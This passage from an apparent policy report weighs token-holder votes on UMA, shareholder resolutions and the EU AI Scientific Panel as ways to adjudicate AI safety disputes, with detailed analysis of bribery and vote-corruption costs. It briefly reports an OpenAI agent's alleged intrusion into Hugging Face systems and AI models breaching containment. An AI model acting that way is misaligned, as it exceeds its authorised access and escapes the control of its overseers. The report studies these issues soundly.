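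The third figure depends on turnout, which in early 2025 averaged 92% of staked tokens and never fell below 67%. At 92%, a group with just over 27% of the stake can keep the other side below the threshold. At 67%, it needs just over 2%, worth about $81,000. A developer accused of breaking its safety framework might be satisfied with blocking a verdict in this way.

Even if the token became worthless, people who used 65% of the existing stake to pass a false verdict would lose only $2.6 million. If a new AI model would earn its developer $1 billion in its first year, a one-day delay would cost the developer about $2.7 million in revenue. For a model that would earn $100 million, a ten-day delay would cost the same amount. Protecting a verdict worth $1 billion would require staked tokens worth at least $1.5 billion, nearly 380 times their current value.

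The protection also changes with the token's price. At the record price of $43.37 in February 2021, 12.9 million tokens would have been worth about $559 million. Rahman and colleagues point out that a successful attack would lower the price, making the next attack cheaper.

Liu and colleagues propose a stronger design. It estimates the possible gain from each false verdict, rejects any question with too little stake behind it, and lets anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that voters supported a wrong answer, those voters lose their stake, which is used to compensate the people they harmed. In simulations with past Polymarket and UMA data under the researchers' baseline assumptions, 99% of accepted questions needed no more than about $120 in voter rewards.

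This design would be hard to use for AI safety. It uses the amount bet to estimate the gain, but most of a developer's gain would come from selling its product. If the estimate included those sales, the system would probably reject a question about a major release because too little was staked. Relying on a trusted reviewer also brings back the appointed authority that the method was supposed to avoid.

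### A bribe that costs nothing

An attacker may not need to buy tokens or pay anyone. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a bribe devised by Andrew Miller. Voters receive a reward P for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. The briber promises to pay P plus a small extra amount, ε (epsilon), to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. If P is $100 and ε is $1, a voter faces these payoffs:

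| | Most others vote for the true answer | Most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the true answer | $100 | $0 |
| Vote for the false answer | $101 from the briber | $100 |

The false vote pays more in both columns, so voters who care only about money choose it whatever they expect others to do. The false answer then wins and the briber owes nothing. The briber only has to convince voters that the promise will be kept, for example by locking the money in a blockchain program.

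A year earlier, Buterin had considered a simpler bribe, in which someone with 1% of the votes offers a tiny payment for a false answer. He thought it would fail in practice because voters would still expect everyone else to tell the truth. Miller's version works even on voters who expect the attack to fail, because the briber covers their loss if it does.

UMA's direct penalties offer little protection against bribery. If every staker lost 0.1%, the total would be about $4,100, so a briber could outbid the penalties with a deposit of a few thousand dollars. The expected fall in the token's price is a better deterrent, but only for large holders. Small holders suffer the fall however they vote, so it gives them no reason to refuse a bribe. A holder whose votes could decide the outcome has to weigh the bribe against the loss in value of their own tokens. Rahman and colleagues found that 13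 wallets controlled more than 65% of UMA's votes. This concentration makes this kind of bribery harder but ordinary collusion easier.

The secret ballot does not prevent bribery either, because voters reveal their choices in the second stage and the briber can then see whom to pay. A voter can also prove their vote before that stage by disclosing the secret number, as Schuh acknowledges for a similar design.

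Buterin examined several defences. In one, voters in each round decide who deserved a reward in the previous round, so the attacker has to corrupt every future round as well. But if the attacker really paid everyone in one distant round, voters in all the earlier rounds would have a reason to cooperate.

Paul Sztorc, who designed an early prediction market, suggested large deposits, with losses that grow as the vote gets closer. In a nearly even split, the minority would lose everything, so the briber would have to promise voters more than their whole deposit. This raises the sum an attacker must have available but does not stop a rich attacker. It would also make it far riskier to cast an honest minority vote on a vague question. UMA's voters already object to much smaller penalties. In response to Lee's proposal, one called the charge for a missed vote unreasonably high.

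Voters could also try to exploit the briber by splitting their votes, with 51% for the truth and 49% for the false answer. The truth would win, and the briber would have to pay the 49%. But each voter would earn more by joining the 49%, so the plan would fail.

Buterin conceded that stake-weighted voting systems might survive in practice because some voters value honesty for its own sake. He noted that Bitcoin had survived despite a similar weakness. In his follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), he still argued that a large enough attacker could exploit many of these systems. Some later designs, such as Kleros, draw a random jury from the stakers and allow appeals to larger juries.

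### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute as a UMA question

Suppose that in February 2026 someone had asked UMA's voters, "Did OpenAI release GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required?" Whoever wrote the rules for the question would have strongly influenced the verdict. Requiring voters to apply the safeguards column as written would have favoured the Midas Project, while requiring them to follow the company's stated intention would have favoured OpenAI. To stay neutral, the rule-writer would have had to leave this central disagreement open.

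As Polymarket describes the process, anyone could have proposed an answer, including OpenAI and the Midas Project. With a whitelist, an approved proposer would have had to make the first proposal. If that proposer had answered no, the Midas Project could have disputed the answer for $750, then disputed the second proposal for another $750 to get a vote. It would have had to dispute each proposal within the challenge window, because an answer stands if nobody objects.

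Voters would have seen the framework, the system card and both sides' public statements. They could not have ordered OpenAI to hand over its monitoring records, early drafts of the framework or the Safety Advisory Group's discussions. UMA's *FAQs* limit the service to claims that voters can check against public evidence. The *FAQs* list confirmed hacks as suitable, so UMA could have handled the question of whether an intrusion took place at Hugging Face. It would have been much less suited to deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy, since even OpenAI had no robust test for that.

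The literal reading would have been one focal point, because any voter could see in a minute that the safeguards entry contained no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's explanation would have been another, because it was the only official account of what the company had meant. Some voters might have voted no because no authority had found a violation. The literal reading probably had a slight advantage, but 65% agreement would have been far from certain. A 50-50 answer can divide the money in a bet, but it would not have settled whether OpenAI should add the safeguards.

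Narrower questions, such as whether the entry mentioned autonomy or whether OpenAI had published a safeguards report by a given date, would have given voters a clearer focal point. But answering them would not have established what the framework required.

A verdict would also have needed a means of enforcement. Polymarket's program can enforce a verdict because it holds the bettors' money, but no program controls the release of an AI model. OpenAI could have agreed beforehand to lock up a sum that it would lose if the vote went against it. A larger sum would have given the company more reason to keep its commitments, but also more reason to corrupt the vote.

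## Turnout, concentration and conflicts of interest in stake-weighted votes

How hard it is to corrupt a stake-weighted vote depends on who holds the tokens, how many of them vote, and what else the voters own. UMA's votes on Polymarket bets provide most of the evidence, because the blockchain records both the votes and the bets. However, those records show only wallets. One person may use several wallets, and a wallet may vote on behalf of several people.

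### How often people dispute an answer

In the data Nechepurenko collected up to the end of November 2025, people disputed only about 1% of proposed answers, and 1,403 of the 1,604 disputes just restarted the process with a new proposal.

The dispute rate varied widely between versions of the software that connects Polymarket's questions to UMA. It was 2.6% on version 2 (711 of 27,831 proposals) and 0.3% on version 4 (144 of 55,132). Version 4 uses a newer form of UMA's oracle that can restrict proposals to a whitelist of approved proposers, who may well make fewer careless mistakes. But the versions also handled different questions at different times, and Nechepurenko could not establish which past questions were subject to the whitelist, so the restriction may not explain the difference.

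A whitelist also gives its members considerable influence, because token holders have no say in the 99% or so of cases that nobody disputes.

Disputes became much more common in 2026. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reported that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had triggered disputes by mid-May, more than in the whole of 2025. According to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, UMA's process settled 230 contracts in April, up from 79 six months earlier. Traders had exchanged more than $1 billion on the April contracts, an average of over $4.3 million each. These reports do not always distinguish contracts that were challenged once from those that went to a vote, so the votes cannot be counted reliably from them.

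Polymarket has responded to such figures by saying that the problem affects only 0.2% of its contracts, according to Webull. That rate is less relevant to AI safety than to ordinary betting, because an adjudicator would hear only disputed cases, not the 99% of questions that are settled without dispute.

### Turnout depends on what is counted

UMA's turnout is very high as a share of staked tokens, averaging 92% in early 2025, as the previous section noted. But only about a fifth of the tokens in circulation were staked in mid-2026. If turnout among stakers was still 92% then, about 18% of the tokens in circulation took part in a typical vote. An organisation that lets every token vote without staking would report the same participation as 18% turnout.

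Staking raises measured turnout partly because people who do not want to vote have little reason to stake. The penalty for missing a vote, 0.1% of the stake, has a similar effect. At the 20.7% return UMA paid in mid-2026, missing about 190 votes would cancel a year's income from staking. If all 230 of April's contracts had gone to a vote, a staker who voted on none of them would have lost about a fifth of their staked tokens that month.

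Many token-governed organisations have no such penalty. Someone with a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens then has little reason to study a proposal, because their vote will almost never change the result. Large holders have more reason to vote, so low turnout tends to increase their share of the votes cast.

Penalties can make people vote, but not study the question. April's 230 contracts came to nearly eight a day, and a voter can avoid the penalty without effort by copying the expected majority. Several people told DL News that UMA's token holders often vote this way, and the outlet saw a screenshot in which one holder admitted voting against their own view of the right answer. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the incentives.

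The same would probably happen in a vote on AI safety, where the evidence takes longer to read. A system card can run to dozens of pages, and a voter who has to judge several in a week would be tempted to vote the way the largest holders do. Even if every token holder voted, people affected by an AI system who own no tokens would have no vote.

### A few wallets hold about half the votes

Three analyses found that UMA's votes are concentrated in a few wallets. Rahman and colleagues found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes. Nine wallets cast roughly half of all the votes used to settle Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money's report on a Bloomberg analysis, *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions* (Nicole and Pogkas, 2026). The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most individual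 disputes, according to Chepkova's report on a Wall Street Journal analysis, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026).

An earlier estimate, in The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, was lower, putting the top ten voters' holdings at about 6.5 million tokens, or 30% of the average number used in a vote.

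| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Defiant | Tokens held by the top voters, compared with average turnout | Ten voters: about 30% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Share of votes controlled by the largest wallets | Five wallets: 45.6% |
| Nicole and Pogkas | All votes used in Polymarket disputes over three years | Nine wallets: about half |
| Osipovich and Kessler | Voting power within each dispute over the past year | Ten wallets: over half in most disputes |

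The Defiant and Rahman and colleagues both used data from the analytics service Dune, yet five wallets in one measurement have a larger share of the votes than ten voters in the other, so the two measurements must differ in date or method. Still, in three of the four measurements, ten wallets or fewer have about half of the votes.

With half of the votes cast, the nine wallets could together block a verdict but not impose one. At 92% turnout, their votes equal 46% of all staked tokens. Everyone else holds 54%, less than the 65% that an answer needs to win. To pass their own answer, the nine wallets would need another 19% of the stake, or about two-fifths of the other votes cast. They have much less influence if they disagree with one another, and these figures do not show that they act together.

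A developer that wanted only to block a verdict would therefore need to win over just a handful of wallet owners, though it would first have to identify them.

### Voters who have bet on the answer

Osipovich and Kessler also linked at least 60% of the voters active in UMA over the past year directly to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had money bet on the outcome.

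A voter with a Polymarket account may have no bet on the disputed question, so the 60% figure is not a rate of conflicts of interest. The one-in-five figure is closer to that, but it counts a dispute in which one tiny holder had a small bet the same as one in which the largest holder stood to gain millions. It may also be too low, because a voter can bet from a second wallet that nobody has linked to the first.

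Voters with a conflict of interest may still vote honestly. Someone who studies a question carefully and concludes that the answer is yes may both bet on yes and vote for it, so researchers would expect votes to match bets even if every voter were honest. To detect dishonesty, they would need to look at disputes with a clear correct answer and check whether voters with bets were wrong more often than voters without them.

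But the incentive to be dishonest is strong. Suppose a voter holds 1% of the staked tokens, worth about $41,000 at the December 2026 price. Voting for a losing answer costs 0.1% of that, or $41. If the voter has a 1% chance of deciding the result, any bet that pays more than about $4,100 makes it profitable to vote for the answer they bet on instead of the one that seems most likely to win. A larger holder loses more if a visibly false verdict lowers the token's price, but most disputes are too obscure or ambiguous to have that effect.

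A community group, UMA.rocks, removed a prominent member known as "Scout" over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on questions while holding bets on them, and told the Journal that the only alternative to conflicted traders was "morons with no conflict of interest." This argument has some merit, because people with money at stake read the rules and search for evidence, and few others would bother to do so for a question like this year's dispute over a celebrity pregnancy.

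Besides Scout's two options, an adjudicator can pay people to study a case and exclude anyone who stands to gain from the outcome. This would be difficult for UMA because its voters are anonymous. If it excluded wallets with open bets, their owners could bet from other wallets.

AI safety votes would have the same problem, but it would be harder to see, because a voter's shares in an AI developer, job at a rival or contract to supply computer chips would not be recorded on a public blockchain as Polymarket bets are.

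### Three disputed markets

Traders who complain about a verdict may mean that the voters got the facts wrong or that the question was so badly written that either answer was defensible. Better voters would help with the first problem but do little about the second. Three well-known disputes involve these problems to different degrees.

Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April 2025. The market resolved as yes in late March, but the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. In *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, Jakobson called the resolution premature and attributed it to one large UMA holder. Rahman and colleagues cite the case as an example of how voters may be afraid to oppose a large holder who backs a wrong answer early.

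Of the three cases, this comes closest to a plainly wrong verdict. The yes side had some defence, because the question did not ask about a signature and officials had announced in February that they had agreed on terms. Asking about a signature would not have reduced the large holder's voting power, but it would have removed that defence and made a false answer more obvious to everyone else.

Strategy, a company that holds large reserves of bitcoin, disclosed in a regulatory filing on 1 June 2026 that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket had a market with more than $60 million in trading volume on whether the company would sell any by 31 May. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports that two later-dated versions of the question resolved as yes without dispute. So people agreed that the sale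 had happened but disagreed about whether it had to become public before the deadline.

Polymarket settled that point itself on 1 June by adding a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power then went to no. One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that the voters had no choice because Polymarket had changed the rules. Another had paid about 70 cents each for nearly 50,000 yes shares that became worthless.

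The verdict was right if the note was a fair reading of the original rules, but wrong if the question was whether the sale took place by 31 May. The near-unanimous vote does not help decide which, because the note had given all voters the same answer to converge on. The vote mainly shows that whoever can clarify a question after the event may have more influence than the token holders.

Fewer than 1% of the questions in Nechepurenko's data received such a note. In about 83% of the cases where a clarification applied to a request, it came after the request opened but before anyone proposed an answer. A clarification at that stage can resolve an ambiguity before it causes a dispute, but people may already have bet based on the old wording.

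A rule like the one in Polymarket's note would reward AI developers for disclosing incidents late. The Hugging Face intrusion peaked by 13 July but became public only on 16 July. If voters had to decide whether an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems by 15 July, the answer under such a rule would be no.

**Peace with Iran, June 2026.** The stalled $345 million market that Dina describes required a "permanent" end to hostilities, but by 15 June the United States and Iran had announced only an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

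The main problem here was that the question was ambiguous. "Permanent" could describe what the parties promised, which voters could check by reading the agreement, or how long the peace would last, which nobody could check in June. An interim agreement does not seem to promise permanent peace, so there was a reasonable case for voting no. But a voter who thought the agreement had ended the war in practice would not have been making an error of fact. AI developers use similarly ambiguous words. OpenAI described the remaining risk from GPT-5.3-Codex as "sufficiently minimized" without giving a figure that voters could compare with the evidence.

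A 2025 market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit raised the same difficulty in a simpler form. The market attracted $237 million. According to The Defiant, a menswear expert said the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one. More evidence about the clothes could not have settled the question.

### The replies, the lawsuit and the alternatives

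UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur responded to the suit dispute by saying there was no evidence anyone had manipulated UMA. The Defiant agreed at the time that nobody had proved manipulation. The Journal's later analysis weakened this 2025 defence by finding opportunities for manipulation, though it did not prove that any had occurred.

Polymarket has been more willing to admit problems. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" and said improvements were coming. The company told Outlook Money it was strengthening its infrastructure to make settlement more transparent and reliable. Some critics think it should take back the job of settling disputes, which Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, said "should be Polymarket's responsibility". Polymarket's rival Kalshi already settles its own disputes, under rules filed with a federal regulator.

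Polymarket had a legal reason to hand disputes to outsiders. Chepkova explains that the move to UMA in 2022 strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore platform beyond the reach of US regulators. An AI developer might also favour an outside vote so that it could blame the voters for a bad decision.

It is also unclear how much control Polymarket has kept. The Defiant's report on the Strategy market says the company cannot override a vote, but Nechepurenko found that the software lets administrators pause a question, reset it or, under certain conditions, enter a result by hand. Administrators seldom used these powers, since the logs up to November 2025 contain only 17 pause or flag events and ten administrative ones. The existence of these powers also does not show that anyone used them to change a verdict.

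In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a new lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for determining the truth is open to manipulation. The case brings that process before a court, which can demand evidence about who owns the wallets involved.

Some critics want to remove the voters altogether. Galaxy Research, a cryptocurrency research group, proposed that platforms fix the criteria when a market opens and settle verifiable events automatically. Hyperliquid, another blockchain platform, began doing something similar in May 2026. Its network operators run software that reads a data source chosen in advance, with no token vote as a fallback. This works for a price or a score, but there is no data feed for whether a safety framework requires a particular safeguard.

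Letting an AI model read the evidence is a more flexible option. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains, in which language models answered 1,660 Polymarket questions with 89.3% accuracy. The models scored 99.7% on sports but only 84.3% on politics, where the wording of questions tends to be more open to argument. Newer models would probably judge the facts more accurately, but a developer's own model could hardly be a neutral judge of that developer.

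Polymarket still used its two-challenge process in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a question about whether anyone had moved bitcoins from wallets attributed to bitcoin's unidentified inventor. Traders had challenged two proposed yes answers, and the question had gone to final review.

### Shareholder votes on AI risk

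Investors already cast stake-weighted votes on AI at the companies that build it. Shareholders of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have proposed resolutions on AI risks, usually asking the company to publish a report or strengthen its oversight. These resolutions are generally advisory, so the board may ignore one even if it passes.

The weight of each vote differs between these companies. An ordinary share in Microsoft or Amazon carries one vote. Alphabet and Meta have a special class of shares, held mostly by their founders, with ten votes each. If founders own a fraction s of a company's shares, all with ten votes, and every other share has one, the founders' fraction of the votes is

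f = 10s / (1 + 9s).

A founder with 13% of the shares would therefore have 60% of the votes and could defeat any resolution alone. If the founder voted against a resolution, the published result would also understate its support among other investors. If all the other investors voted, support among them would be the published figure divided by 0.4.

| Published support | Support among other shareholders |
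|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 40% | 100% |

A 20% result at such a company could thus reflect as much outside support as a 50% result at a company with equal votes per share and no dominant holder. Any comparison of results across the four companies has to correct for this first.

Shareholder votes avoid some of UMA's problems. Companies know who their largest investors are, and regulators require many of those investors to disclose their holdings. Shareholders don't lose money for voting with the minority, so the result is better evidence of what they think. But shareholders rarely vote on a disputed fact. An investor who votes for a report on AI risk may consider the company unsafe, or may only want more information.

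Stake-weighted voting also has a built-in conflict of interest, because every shareholder profits when the company sells more, even if it released the product too early. Shareholders bear some of the cost if an accident leads to lawsuits, but not the harm to people outside the company. Large index funds have a somewhat broader interest than a founder does because they own shares in most listed companies. If one developer's AI system damages thousands of other businesses, the funds can lose money on their shares in those businesses too.

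## How expert panels are chosen, weighted and heard

Members of an expert panel get their votes from whoever appoints them, rather than by buying shares as investors do. The European Union's Scientific Panel is a useful example because its rules are public and it has discussed recent cases in which developers lost control of AI models. Its 60 members help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

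### How the EU chose its panel

Candidates for the European Commission's AI Scientific Panel needed a PhD or equivalent experience and had to be independent of every AI provider (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). The call for applications also accepted "socio-technical" expertise and knowledge of AI's effects, so candidates did not have to be computer scientists (European Commission, 2025). Members' two-year terms began in June 2026, when the Commission announced the appointments (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

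The Commission had to consider nationality and gender as well as expertise when choosing the panel. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway should have between one and three members if qualified people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the under-represented gender. On the Commission's list of members, 49 of the 60 are nationals of these countries, one more than the minimum. The country limit stops any one state from dominating the panel, but it can exclude a country's fourth-best candidate in favour of a weaker one from elsewhere.

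Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that people might reasonably think compromises them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes these declarations. The Act also bars them from taking instructions from anyone, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Most members work at universities.

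### From a suspicion to a qualified alert

The panel's strongest formal power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office. The Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Article 68 of the Act makes issuing these alerts one of the panel's tasks. Members can start preparing one at any time on their own initiative. A watchdog such as the Midas Project could send them evidence but could not make them act on it.

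The grounds in the European Commission's *Article 90* are that the panel has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the law presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities named in those conditions if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations.

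Suspicion is a much lower standard than proof. However, neither ground for an alert covers a broken promise. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the panel could have warned that the model was dangerous, but not issued an alert simply because OpenAI had departed from its own framework.

Members can gather evidence themselves, and if three of them ask, the chair may arrange a hearing with outside parties. To get a developer's internal records, the member leading the task, called the rapporteur, must show that the task is impossible without them and get approval from a third of the panel (20 people when all seats are filled). The AI Office then has two weeks to grant or refuse the request. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the records, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors (normally two) may read them.

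Issuing the alert requires a simple majority of all members, so 31 of the 60 must support it however many vote. If only 40 members voted, 31 votes would be 78% of those cast. The panel's rules must also cover a "silence procedure", which normally counts members who do not object as agreeing. Using it for alerts would make the threshold much easier to reach.

When an alert depends on confidential records, at least 28 of the 31 supporters have to rely on what three colleagues tell them, so their votes are far from independent.

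The alert must name a point of contact at the provider and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office has two weeks to process it, starting when the alert is complete, and can ask for more information. The office then either closes the alert or pursues it. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, it can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take safety measures. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for records, but not when it closes an alert.

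The panel therefore only advises. Even when an alert is unanimous, the Commission "may" use its powers under Article 90 but does not have to.

The Commission's public accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 mention no qualified alert. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation does not expressly list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models for a year from August 2025, until its full powers began. But there was no panel for the first ten months of that period.

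So far, the panel's visible influence has come through informal advice. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how far people can still monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result.

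*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify such answers, because the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. The panel could help, since the Commission may appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

### Discussion and structured rounds

A majority vote records only which side each member took, so a member who is 51% sure that a model is dangerous counts the same as one who is 99% sure. Panels that need a probability or a quantity must combine their members' estimates in some other way.

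The most familiar way for a panel to reach an answer is to talk until everyone accepts one. Discussion lets a specialist correct a colleague's mistake before it affects the result, and it can reveal that two people have been using the same word differently. But it also gives senior or talkative members more influence than their knowledge justifies. People who still disagree may give in to end the meeting, and a reader of the final statement cannot tell how many did.

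Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to reduce this pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire privately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates. The process repeats for several rounds. Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first. After five questionnaires and some corrections by the researchers, they ranged from 167 to 360.

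Agreement increased greatly, but nobody could check whether the final range was right. People may move towards the middle because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out. UMA's voters also converge between rounds, but unlike Delphi's experts, they lose tokens if they end up in the minority.

Delphi has done fairly well where researchers could check the answers. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments that compared it with other methods. Delphi did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. It did better than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Many of these experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about specialists judging a new AI system.

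The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps Delphi's private estimates but restores open discussion. Each expert first gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the true value lies within the range. The group then sees everyone's anonymised answers and discusses the differences with a facilitator. The experts don't have to agree; each makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these.

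Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* by asking 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages almost always beat individual members, and the second round improved on the first, partly because discussion had cleared up ambiguous wording. An AI safety panel would also benefit from clearing up wording, since much of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about what a sentence meant. Discussion could at least have separated members who disagreed about the model from those who disagreed about the rule.

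### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

IDEA usually gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed a different approach, the "classical model", in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. Their scores determine their weight on the questions the panel needs to answer.

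For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which the expert thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value. These values create four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The calibration score measures how well an expert meets this standard:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here N is the number of test questions, pᵢ is the expected share of answers in interval i, and sᵢ is the observed share. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, commonly used to test whether counts differ from what chance would produce. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected shares by at least this much by chance.

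An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score:

K = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

In this formula, rᵢ is the fraction of the plausible range that interval i covers. K is high when an expert puts most of the probability into a narrow range, and the organiser averages it over the questions. The expert's weight is proportional to C × K, or zero if C is below a chosen cutoff. Cooke's weights reward precision as well as accuracy, unlike the log-odds weights for yes-or-no votes, which reward only accuracy.

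Suppose two security specialists estimate, for each of ten AI models, the percentage of simulated attacks it completed. The cautious specialist typically answers 20, 50 and 80, and the confident one typically answers 45, 50 and 55. For simplicity, assume that each specialist's range is equally wide on all ten questions and that the possible answers run from 0 to 100.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
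|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score (C) | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score (K) | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| C × K | 0.155 | 0.0032 |
| Share of the total weight | 98% | 2% |

The confident expert is nearly eight times as informative, but six of the ten true answers fell outside that expert's ranges, when only one should have. In the result, this poor calibration outweighs the extra informativeness. A common cutoff of 0.05 would exclude this expert altogether.

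The panel then judges a new model, and both experts again give their typical answers. If probability is spread evenly within each interval, the cautious expert's answers imply a 42.5% chance that the model can complete more than 55% of the attacks, and the confident expert's imply a 5% chance. Equal weights give 24%, while Cooke's weights give about 42%. A regulator that demanded extra safeguards above 30% would therefore demand them under Cooke's weights but not under equal weights.

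### Does Cooke's weighting work?

Organisers have used the classical model in dozens of studies, on subjects such as volcanoes, disease and nuclear safety. Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed 33 of them in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 when the researchers used the same test questions to set the weights and to score the result.

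Critics pointed out that this test is unfair because the weights had been fitted to those questions. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, Clemen (2008) examined 14 earlier studies, scoring each test question with weights based on the others. Performance weights did better in only nine, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke therefore repeated their own comparison, setting the weights with 80% of the questions and scoring them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would have about a one in a thousand chance of happening if the two methods were equally good.

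Even this result needs care, because the score was the product of calibration and information, the same quantity that Cooke's weights aim to raise. On the held-out questions, performance weighting had about three-quarters of the calibration score of equal weighting and roughly twice the information, so it won by giving narrower but somewhat less reliable answers. That may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but it is less attractive when the main worry is a rare disaster outside the expected range.

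Another objection is that differences between experts may be mostly luck, in which case past scores would be a poor guide to future ones. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) tested this in *Expert Forecasting With and Without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, using 530 experts and 580 test questions. They repeatedly shuffled experts' answers at random within each panel. The shuffled panels almost never showed differences as large as the real ones, so some experts were better than others.

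For AI safety, the harder problem is finding suitable test questions. Unpublished evaluation results would work well for disputes about what a model can do, if the organiser got them from a government testing centre or another source the experts had not seen. There are no comparable questions about AI catastrophes, so an organiser would have to assume that people who predict test results well also predict disasters well.

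### Who is an expert on AI risk?

The people who build AI are the obvious candidates, but technical knowledge did not give the researchers in one large survey stable views about the future of their own field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When they were asked about full automation of every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116. The questions differ, but a 69-year gap is hard to justify because an occupation consists of tasks.

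Many AI experts know little about safety research. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals may all seek resources and resist shutdown. Someone needs to know that idea to have good reasons for rejecting it.

Choosing people who specialise in AI risk creates the opposite problem, because people who think a danger is small seldom devote their careers to it. The average of specialists' views therefore partly reflects who entered the field. The EU panel reduces this problem by mixing specialities, from cybersecurity to the measurement of computing power. But all its members have an equal vote on an alert, including those whose speciality has little to do with the risk.

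### Testing the experts' forecasts

From June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest early attempt to compare risk specialists with proven forecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI and other global risks and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. They forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

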